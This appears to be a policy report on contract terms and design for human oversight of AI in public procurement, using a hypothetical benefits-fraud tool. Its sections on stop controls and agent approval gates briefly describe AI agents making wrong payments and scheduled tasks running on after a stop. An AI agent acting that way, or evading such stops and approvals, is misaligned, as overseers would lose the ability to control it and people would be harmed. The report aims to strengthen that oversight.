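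A 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA* tested 457 hospital clinicians on the causes of patients' breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Some of the images highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, which should have been a warning sign.

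The final assumption, that explanations help people tell good outputs from bad ones, has the most direct evidence against it. In a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with a language model's help, and explanations made them rely more on both its right and its wrong answers. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly reports that the amount of detail changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they judged it.

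Explanations can reduce overreliance on an AI when they make its answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with an AI's advice. Explanations had little effect when checking them took about as much effort as solving the maze, but they reduced overreliance on hard mazes when they made the AI's mistakes easy to spot. In Kim's 2025 experiment, people also relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

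The agency could require each flag to name the records behind it and display the relevant lines side by side, which is more specific than requiring the system to "explain the output". An explanation such as "Income volatility contributed 0.31 to the score" gives a caseworker nothing to check. If the explanation is instead "The employer reported 14 more hours in March than the claimant declared", the caseworker can open both documents and will easily see if one belongs to a different person with the same name.

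Source links also need testing. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news, and 31% of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Newer products may well be better. The agency could sample 50 links during acceptance and count how many of the cited passages support the answer, which would take one person perhaps a day.

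### Technical and commercial objections

Some sellers object that they can't explain a model they didn't build. GSA's June draft still required tools for human oversight and traceability, according to the law firm Parker Poe's alert *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government sellers, replied in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that firms that integrate or use other companies' models cannot force those companies to disclose the intermediate steps.

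This is a fair objection to a duty to reveal what happens inside the model, but a much weaker one to a duty to record how the product uses the model. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model writes the instructions, chooses which documents the model receives and displays the result, so it can log all of that without the developer's help. It can also measure how often the finished product is wrong.

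The most accurate language models may be too complicated to explain, but a fraud tool that works from a few dozen fields on a form can use a simpler model. Amsterdam chose one for Smart Check, a tool for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. *MIT Technology Review* and its reporting partners described in 2025 how the city used a model with 15 inputs whose workings staff could inspect. The city reduced the bias it found in early tests, but a live pilot showed bias against other groups, and the tool did no better than caseworkers, so Amsterdam abandoned it. Even with an explainable model, the city needed measured error rates to find out that the tool wasn't good enough.

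Sellers' main commercial objection to disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. Crowell & Moring reported that the trade-secret exception in GSA's June draft also covered proprietary source code and model weights. This does little to hinder caseworkers, who need error rates, the meaning of the score and the records behind a flag. A seller can provide all of these without handing over any code. It is harder to decide whether to disclose the weight of each input, since a competitor could use it to copy the tool and a fraudster could use it to avoid being flagged. The agency could agree to keep these input weights confidential while still telling a claimant which facts counted against them.

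The European Union's highest court reached a similar compromise in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling concerns automated decisions under data protection law, so it may not apply where a caseworker genuinely makes the decision.

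A buyer can also lose the use of a system because the vendor keeps its workings secret. The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a private company's software to judge its teachers, and dismissed some of them partly because of their scores. The company treated the software as a trade secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them due process. The judge wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy rather than make the company reveal its secrets. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers could not verify.

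## Declining, overriding and stopping the system

A caseworker who interprets flags correctly will conclude that most of them are wrong, and then needs a way to act on that. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists the powers "not to use" the system and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in one item, and the power to stop the system in another. The Australian clauses use almost the same verbs, and neither text defines them. A seller could therefore build one button marked "reject" and claim that it provides all of these powers except stopping the system.

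### Five different powers

| Power | Example at the benefits agency | What the seller has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | A caseworker handles a claim without running the tool, because the documents are handwritten | A way to take a claim out of screening, and payment software that accepts a claim with no score |
| Disregarding an output | A caseworker sees the flag but decides the claim on the documents alone | A decision screen that doesn't depend on the flag, and no automatic consequence for ignoring it |
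| Overriding an output | A caseworker changes "suspected fraud" to "no concern" | A control that replaces the tool's result in every connected system |
| Reversing an output's effects | The agency restores a payment it suspended last week and corrects what it told the housing office | A record of everything the output triggered, and a way to restore the earlier state |
| Stopping the system | A supervisor turns the tool off for all claims | A control that halts the tool, and access to unfinished cases while it is off |

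Disregarding an output is different from overriding it. Suppose the software suspends a payment five days after raising a flag unless someone clears the flag. If a caseworker decides the flag is wrong but moves on without clearing it, they have disregarded it, and the claimant's payment is still suspended. An override would prevent the suspension, but only if it lasts. If the software screens every claim again overnight and raises the same flag, the caseworker has to clear it again each morning.

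"Reverse the output" is also ambiguous. A seller could argue that it only means changing the result back, and supply an undo button that deletes the flag but leaves the payment suspended. A buyer should write "reverse the output and its effects" and list those effects.

### The Australian circuit breaker

The Digital Transformation Agency's circuit-breaker clause requires two ways to stop the system, one through the seller and one through the buyer's own control. Both are worth having because the buyer's control might fail along with the rest of the software, and the seller's support desk might be unavailable on a weekend.

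The clause doesn't specify who at the agency may use the control or give the instruction. If only the IT manager has permission, a supervisor who notices on Friday evening that the tool is flagging every claim from one town has to find the IT manager first. The contract should name several people who can order a stop, with at least one on every shift.

The seller's own duty to stop the system after an AI incident or hazard is harder to apply, because "hazard" is defined so broadly that the screening tool's known tendency to flag honest people might qualify from the first day of use. In the bespoke set, the buyer can extend the duty to incorrect outputs. This has the same drawback as it does for incident notices, since the tool produces hundreds of incorrect outputs in a normal month.

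Sellers are unlikely to follow these words literally, so in practice each seller would decide for itself how serious a problem must be before it stops the tool. A threshold would be clearer. The tool normally flags about 20 claims a day, so the agency could require the seller to stop the tool if it flags more than 100 in a day.

Stopping the system can also do harm, and only the bespoke set allows for this. Its exception for irreversible harm covers only the seller's own duty, so the seller can't use it to refuse the buyer's instruction. The seller must contact the buyer before relying on the exception, but the clause doesn't cover what happens if the buyer doesn't respond, so the parties should agree on a default.

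The contract's availability target may discourage the seller from stopping the system. The 99.5% target in the template's notes allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. A seller who stopped the tool for two days to protect claimants would miss the target and might owe the buyer money. The contract should not count safety stops as downtime.

Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement*, call the earlier Australian clauses, which also included a circuit breaker, "quite buyer friendly". They expect sellers to seek changes that account for the buyer's responsibilities and for factors outside the seller's control.

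### The European stop requirement

*Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023), the draft behind the first European set of clauses, included a stop button but did not require the system to halt "in a safe state". That requirement is now in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) added it. A buyer whose contract follows the 2023 draft should add those words at renewal.

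A buyer could combine the requirement to stop "immediately", which is only in the Australian wording, with the safe state, which is only in the European wording. The contract could require the system to take on no new work from the moment it is stopped and to reach a defined safe state within, for example, 60 seconds.

European sellers also have a weaker duty to act on their own initiative. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The Australian duty instead applies when there is harm or the prospect of it. The European model clauses are weaker still. They require the seller only to bring the system back into line with the clauses and inform the buyer, so the system could keep running during the repair.

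A European buyer who wants the seller to stop the system in an emergency therefore has to add that duty to the contract. The official commentary on the clauses probably won't help much with the drafting, since Sanchez-Graells finds that it gives little guidance on how to put them into practice.

### What counts as a safe stop

Stopping software that a public service depends on can be safe or dangerous, and the buyer has to work out which before anyone presses the stop button.

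While the tool is off, the benefits agency could either pay every claim or hold them all. Paying everyone for a month would let through about 90 fraudulent claims that the tool would have flagged, while holding every claim would leave 9,900 honest claimants without money. Paying is safer, especially as the agency can screen the month's claims later and try to recover what it lost. An authority that uses AI to screen gun licence applications should probably hold them instead.

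The agency also has to deal with flags that the tool raised before it was stopped. If someone stopped the tool because it was flagging the wrong people, any payments suspended because of those flags need urgent attention. Caseworkers must be able to open the affected files and read the logs while the tool is off. If the seller has put the logs and the tool in the same application, stopping the tool may also cut off access to the logs.

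Being able to stop only part of the system would also help. A supervisor may hesitate to stop screening all 10,000 claims over a fault that affects only the 1,000 from people with two jobs. If the seller provides a switch that stops screening for that group alone, the supervisor is more likely to use it early. The contract should also prevent the seller from restarting the system without the buyer's written agreement, because the seller may be more eager than the buyer to believe that a fault is fixed.

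### Actions that a stop cannot undo

Suppose the agency also uses an AI agent to correct underpayments. The agent sends 40 payments an hour, and after three hours someone notices that it has been paying the wrong people. Stopping the agent prevents further payments but doesn't reverse the 120 it has already sent. The agency can ask for the money back, but some recipients will have spent it.

If each payment were held for 24 hours before it went to the bank, the supervisor could cancel all 120, but every claimant would have to wait an extra day. Deletions are easier to reverse, because the seller can have the agent move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of erasing them, and staff can then restore the originals. Emails are harder, since once somebody has read one, the agency can only send a correction.

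The buyer should ask the seller to list every action the agent can take and say whether each one can be undone, and for how long. Actions that can't be undone are the strongest candidates for requiring a person's approval beforehand.

Stopping an agent immediately can cause damage if it is halfway through a task. For example, if the agent is moving a claimant's record and has deleted the old copy but not yet saved the new one, stopping it loses the record. The seller should therefore design each step so that the agent either completes it or undoes it before halting. The stop control must also cancel the agent's scheduled tasks and withdraw its access to other systems. Otherwise, the agent's instructions might continue to run after it has stopped.

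### A buyer with nobody left to do the work

The power to stop a system is of little use to a buyer that can't manage without the system. If checking a claim by hand takes 15 minutes, checking all 10,000 claims each month would take 2,500 hours, or about 18 full-time staff working 140 hours each. Reviewing only the tool's 585 flags, at half an hour each, takes about two staff. An agency that has run the tool for several years will probably have only those two left.

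Two people can check about 1,100 claims a month by hand. A realistic fallback is for them to check the largest claims and a random sample of the others, accepting that more fraud will get through for a while. The seller can make this easier by providing a list of open cases in an ordinary file format, or a simple set of rules for choosing which claims to check. The same fallback would help if the seller went bankrupt or refused to support a particular use.

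The seller can't keep the agency's staff practised at checking claims by hand, though. The monthly random check of 300 unflagged claims would do that. It would take about 75 hours, and the agency needs it anyway to detect a decline in the tool's performance. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, the agency will have a duty to suspend a risky system even if no one can take over the work, which could happen without some such arrangement.

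### When rejecting takes longer than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to the campaign group Privacy International, which obtained training materials for the tool. EIN, a British immigration law website, reports that officials must write an explanation for a rejection and tick boxes to give their reasons.

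The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, according to a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Staff can accept or reject them, and there are no targets for either. Privacy International attached the tool's manuals to its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, made in August 2025.

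The Home Office deserves some credit for not setting targets, since a target for acceptances would be much worse. But an official with a long queue still has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation, because rejecting it requires an explanation. That requirement doesn't prove that officials accept bad recommendations, and there is a decent argument for it, because the explanations can reveal faults in the tool.

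At the benefits agency, the same rule would take caseworkers about 41 hours a month if they correctly rejected all 495 wrong flags and spent five minutes on each written reason. Requiring reasons for confirmed flags instead would take only seven and a half hours for the 90 real frauds, and caseworkers would be explaining the decisions where a mistake could make someone lose their income. To learn why flags are wrong, the agency could let caseworkers choose a reason from a short list, or ask for a written one in a tenth of rejections.

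### Paying the seller by volume

Suppose the contract pays the seller €2 for each claim that the tool decides without a person. In a normal month, the tool passes 9,415 claims and the seller earns €18,830. The seller loses €2 for each additional claim that goes to a caseworker, so it has a reason to raise the threshold for a flag or make it awkward to take a claim out of screening. Even an honest seller might never get round to improving the reject button.

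A minimum-use commitment gives the buyer a similar motive. If the agency has guaranteed payment for 9,000 automated decisions a month and stops the tool for half a month, it pays €18,000 for about €9,400 worth of decisions. A manager who knows this may be slow to order a stop. The Digital Transformation Agency's template calls for a maximum price and any volume bands, which protects buyers from overspending but doesn't rule out a minimum.

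A fixed monthly fee is better because the seller earns the same whether caseworkers accept or reject the system's recommendations, but the agency must still decide what happens to the fee during a stop. Under the template, the buyer pays nothing while a security incident prevents it from using the service, and the agency could extend this to safety stops. But if payment ended at once, the seller would lose money by admitting to a fault. The parties could agree that the fee continues for the first few days of any stop and then ends until the system is working again, so that neither side loses money at the moment it has to decide whether a stop is needed.

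### When the freedom to disagree counts for nothing

Overseers may formally have all these powers and still follow the system almost every time. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem under data protection law in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

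Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the main dispute was whether a score counts as a decision when a bank has the final say. The CJEU ruled that it does when the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

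The CJEU was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The credit agency could then avoid the rules on automated decisions, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result in the SCHUFA case depended on a finding about how banks behave. A contract term stating that the tool "provides recommendations only" is therefore unlikely to settle whether the tool itself makes the decision, and SCHUFA lost with much the same argument.

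The judgment doesn't set a percentage, and a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that people have stopped thinking. If a tool were right 97% of the time, careful reviewers would agree with it about 97% of the time. The useful comparison is between how often people accept the output and how often it is right. The screening tool's flags are right about 15% of the time, so if caseworkers confirmed 95% of them, they would be free to disagree only in theory.

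The SCHUFA judgment doesn't directly cover the benefits agency, because SCHUFA and the banks it served were separate organisations, whereas the agency both runs the tool and employs the caseworkers. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that the ruling raises issues well beyond credit scoring. An earlier Dutch case is closer to the agency's position. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

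If a flag counts as the decision under the GDPR, the agency can't carry on until someone complains, because the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The agency would most likely rely on legal authorisation, since the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something the law may authorise. The safeguards would still have to include a right to human intervention and a right to contest the decision.

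Regulators have since applied the judgment. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited KSV1870, a credit agency, from calculating scores from a complainant's data for automated decisions without consent. KSV1870's score had led an energy supplier to reject the complainant about a minute after confirming the application. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, reports that the authority found no human involvement in the rejection. The same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain its automated rejections of credit card applications.

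These were easy cases, because nobody reviewed the rejections before they took effect. Cases where a reviewer was involved but always agreed with the system will be harder. PwC Legal advises firms to provide "genuine human intervention" when they rely on SCHUFA scores. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. An agency that wants to rely on its caseworkers' review will need evidence that they sometimes reject the tool's output, and that they do so when it is wrong.

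### Terms that make the option real

A buyer who wants its overseers to be able to use these powers should put the following in the contract or specification:

- a written fallback process that covers payments and open cases, with a rehearsal at least once a year;
- no minimum-use commitment, and no price that depends on whether people accept the outputs;
- an override that takes no longer than acceptance, and that connected systems follow;
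- a waiting period or other means of recovery for each action that the seller can make reversible;
- a stop control for named staff on every shift, and no restart without the buyer's agreement;
- no automatic renewal, which the template already rules out for cloud services in an optional term.

The agency itself should also let caseworkers reject the tool's flags without a manager's permission, and it shouldn't judge caseworkers by how often they agree with the tool.

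The buyer can check several of these terms during acceptance testing. It could time a few caseworkers as they confirm ten flags and reject ten others, then check the next morning whether the rejections still stand after the overnight run. It should also have a supervisor stop the tool on an ordinary working day, without warning the seller, and measure how long it takes until claims are being processed again.

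## Human-in-the-loop design and overreliance

Oversight clauses rest on the assumption, rarely stated in the contract, that a person with the right information and the power to intervene will notice the system's errors, act on them, and improve the overall results. Any of these steps can fail. A caseworker reviewing cases flagged by the system might not notice that a flag is wrong, or might notice but confirm it anyway because the queue is long. Caseworkers might also reject many flags but choose the wrong ones to reject.

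### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials must keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can reliably do the oversight they call for, and Green concluded that most research contradicts this assumption.

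Human reviewers can trust an algorithm too much or override it too often. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. Green thinks the task itself is the problem. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

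Green also objects that these policies make bad systems look safe and move the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. If a contract states that the buyer's staff will review every output, the seller could shift blame to them in the same way.

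Green wants algorithms to be supervised. Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and then get public approval before using it. A buyer can adopt part of this proposal without a new law by making the purchase conditional on a trial with its own caseworkers.

### What defenders of oversight reply

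Human oversight has worked in some cases. When a fault caused a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to show some wrong risk scores, call staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Green also mentions this case. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites other studies in which operators caught automated errors, but describes the evidence as mixed.

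They also regard the main purpose of oversight as reducing risk rather than raising average accuracy. A reviewer who adds a few small mistakes but prevents one disaster may be well worth having. But a buyer who relies on this argument should be able to say which disaster the reviewer would prevent, and how.

Another reply is that laboratory tasks only loosely resemble real oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that people do better at work, where they're busier and get less feedback.

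The benefits agency's best reply to Green is that its caseworkers and its screening tool do different jobs. Green's argument is strongest when the person and the machine see the same information and the machine uses it better. Here, the tool narrows 10,000 claims to 585, and the caseworkers can then open the documents and phone the employer, which the tool can't do.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

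Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective. The first is causal power, meaning the overseer's actions can change what the system does or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy. The third is self-control, so that they can pay attention, decide freely and carry out the decision. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning they want to prevent the harm.

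| Condition | What the seller can supply | What the agency has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Override and stop controls that work | Permission to use them, and payment software that follows them |
| Epistemic access | Error rates, the meaning of the score, the records behind a flag | Its own fraud rate, and a way to check facts with employers |
| Self-control | A screen that doesn't rush or bore people | Enough time, a manageable caseload and freedom from pressure |
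| Fitting intentions | Very little | Sensible targets, careful hiring and managers who accept rejections |

The seller can therefore supply most of the first condition, much of the second and little of the others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers can encourage good intentions by making the work satisfying, but may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm the careers of overseers who have throughput targets, and only an employer can promise that.

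According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The agency can use this to test whether oversight was effective. If it would be unfair to blame a caseworker for a wrongful refusal because they had ninety files to clear by Friday, the oversight was probably not effective. Overseers seem to sense when blame would be unfair. In a drone oversight experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash.

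### Whether professionals correct a biased AI

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained two kinds of AI on the results, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and a "fair" one that ignored both.

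The researchers then recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals and divided them into three groups, one using the fair AI, one using the generic AI and one using no AI. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and earned more if a chosen applicant had worked fast or repaid a lot. The conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, adds that the researchers told participants whether relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

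Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men, as the AI did. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people's choices also followed the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

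However, even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, the professionals in the European experiment chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They followed it often enough to adopt its bias but too rarely to benefit from its accuracy, and on average they earned no more than the group without an AI.

The payment scheme may explain part of this, because it rewarded picking strong performers and never penalised discrimination. Many employers reward their staff similarly. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The benefits agency could write that guidance with the seller's help, for example by telling caseworkers to reject any flag that depends on a payslip the tool has misread.

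### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

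The same researchers now run an automated analysis that adds new experiments as they appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. Results varied so much between experiments that neither average predicts much about a particular office.

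Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, but it supports having the caseworker check facts the tool has no access to, rather than give a second opinion on the same form. The analysis excluded simple predictive models, so it applies more to the agency's language model than to its screening tool.

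The two systems probably need different kinds of oversight. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot suggestions on caseworkers who help people with programmes such as food stamps. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the answers right, and the suggestions ranged from 53% to 100% accurate. Even the least accurate suggestions were slightly better than an unaided caseworker, which is the situation that worries Green. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a chatbot of this kind improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. That is a good reason to buy one, but it doesn't show that caseworkers can catch the chatbot's mistakes. An agency that uses a chatbot for benefit rules would do better to have a specialist check a sample of its answers against the rules than to rely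 on each caseworker's judgement.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 decisions, the AI's answer led physicians to correct 110 mistakes and to abandon 23 correct answers.

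The sources helped the physicians when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the AI ran on Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the best current model. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but they might look just as well supported. Showing the records behind a flag is still worthwhile, but caseworkers have to check that the records support it.

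### How much good review does at the benefits agency

The screening tool flags 495 honest claims and 90 fraudulent ones each month, and misses 10 frauds. Suppose caseworkers reject a share *r* of the wrong flags and a share *w* of the right ones, and the agency refuses every claim whose flag they confirm. Then:

honest claimants refused = 495(1 − *r*)

frauds missed = 10 + 90*w*

The 10 stays in the second formula however good the caseworkers are, because those claims never reach them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the more general point that oversight in public services depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

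| Caseworkers' decisions | Honest claimants refused | Frauds missed | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every flag | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| *r* = 0.2, *w* = 0.1 | 396 | 19 | 17% |
| *r* = 0.6, *w* = 0.1 | 198 | 19 | 29% |
| *r* = 0.6, *w* = 0.3 | 198 | 37 | 24% |
| Reject every flag | 0 | 100 | No refusals |

Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.6 spares 198 honest people a month from refusal, but about seven in ten refusals are still wrong. With *w* at 0.1, caseworkers would have to reject 84% of the wrong flags before half the refusals were right. An agency that described its review as a safeguard without measuring *r* could be refusing hundreds of honest people a month.

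In the last row, the agency ignores the tool and pays everyone, so it misses 100 frauds and refuses nobody. Using the tool with *r* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.1 catches 81 of those frauds but refuses 198 honest claimants. That is worthwhile only if a missed fraud is at least 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (198 ÷ 81). With *r* = 0.2, a missed fraud has to be 4.9 times as bad. Some agencies might accept the first ratio, but the second seems hard to defend when a refusal can leave a family without rent money.

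Whether overriding an AI does more good than harm depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one, but that AI was right 75% of the time, so there were many more correct answers to spoil. In the figures above, most of the tool's flags are wrong. If caseworkers rejected 44% of the wrong flags and 32% of the right ones, as participants did with the AI's advice in one condition, they would reject 217 wrong flags and 29 right ones. With judgement no better than the participants', they would correct more than seven times as many errors as they added.

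A buyer should therefore be careful with general claims that overriding helps or hurts. It needs to know how often its own system's outputs are right, then estimate *r* and *w* for its own staff.

### Design choices a contract can specify

One option is to have caseworkers record their own view before they see the system's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though people liked the most effective designs least. Green also lists the method as promising. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, so their experiment can't show whether answering first helped. It does show that recording both answers makes it possible to count how often the AI changed a decision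 for the better or the worse.

The benefits agency would need to adapt the method, because a caseworker who receives only flagged claims knows that each one has a flag. The agency could mix in the 300 unflagged claims that it checks at random each month and hide the flags until the caseworker has recorded a view. About one in ten of the combined claims would be fraudulent. If recording a view takes three minutes per claim, this step would add about 44 hours of work a month. The specification would have to require an interface that can hide the flag and store the caseworker's decisions before and after seeing it, since a buyer can't easily add these features later.

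Seeded test cases, which are old claims with known answers mixed in with live ones, also let the agency estimate *r* and *w*. It can't do this from live claims unless someone investigates them all. If caseworkers rejected 12 of 20 seeded false flags in a month, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. After a year of similar results, with 240 cases, the range would narrow to about 54% to 66%. The agency can then give caseworkers data on their own performance, as EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends. There is less evidence that seeding improves decisions than that it measures them.

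Workload limits may matter more than either of these. If the agency cut its two reviewers to one, each flag would get about 14 minutes instead of half an hour. The seller controls the number of flags, though not the staffing, so the contract could require the agency's consent for any change that raises the number above 650 a month. It could also require the software to release a payment when nobody has reviewed the flag in time, so that a backlog doesn't cause refusals.

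Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to a system. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

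Yu and colleagues think habit is a more likely explanation for the extra approvals than better code from the AI agents, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. They had no direct measure of code quality, however, and the code may have improved enough by the end to justify some of the extra approvals. They suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals. At the benefits agency, even five confirmations in a row would be suspicious, because a caseworker who judged every flag perfectly would confirm all five in only about one in 12,000 sets of five flags. The software could send such runs to a colleague to check.

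### Approval points for AI agents

An approval point is a step at which an AI agent has to wait for a person's consent. The agency's payment agent sends 320 payments in an eight-hour day. Approving each one would take 16 hours at three minutes per payment, so the agency would need two people who did nothing else. They would probably soon be clicking "approve" without reading.

This habit, called approval fatigue, is common among people who use agents to write software. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time, and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that people trust an agent or have checked its work.

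*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt lacked information users needed to decide, such as what a command would do to their files. Problem reports omit cases where a prompt prevented harm, so they can't show whether requiring approval is worthwhile overall.

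Turning on automatic approval isn't always careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been moving from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (on the loop), which can work if someone is actually watching and the agent's actions can be undone.

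A buyer can reduce fatigue by requiring approval only for the actions that need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Which of these happens depends on how much damage the action could do and whether anyone can undo it. The agency could forbid its agent from changing bank details but let small payments through with a 24-hour delay. A person would have to approve large payments and payments to recently changed accounts. If one payment in ten needed approval, a caseworker could spend ten minutes on each of those and finish in under five and a half hours.

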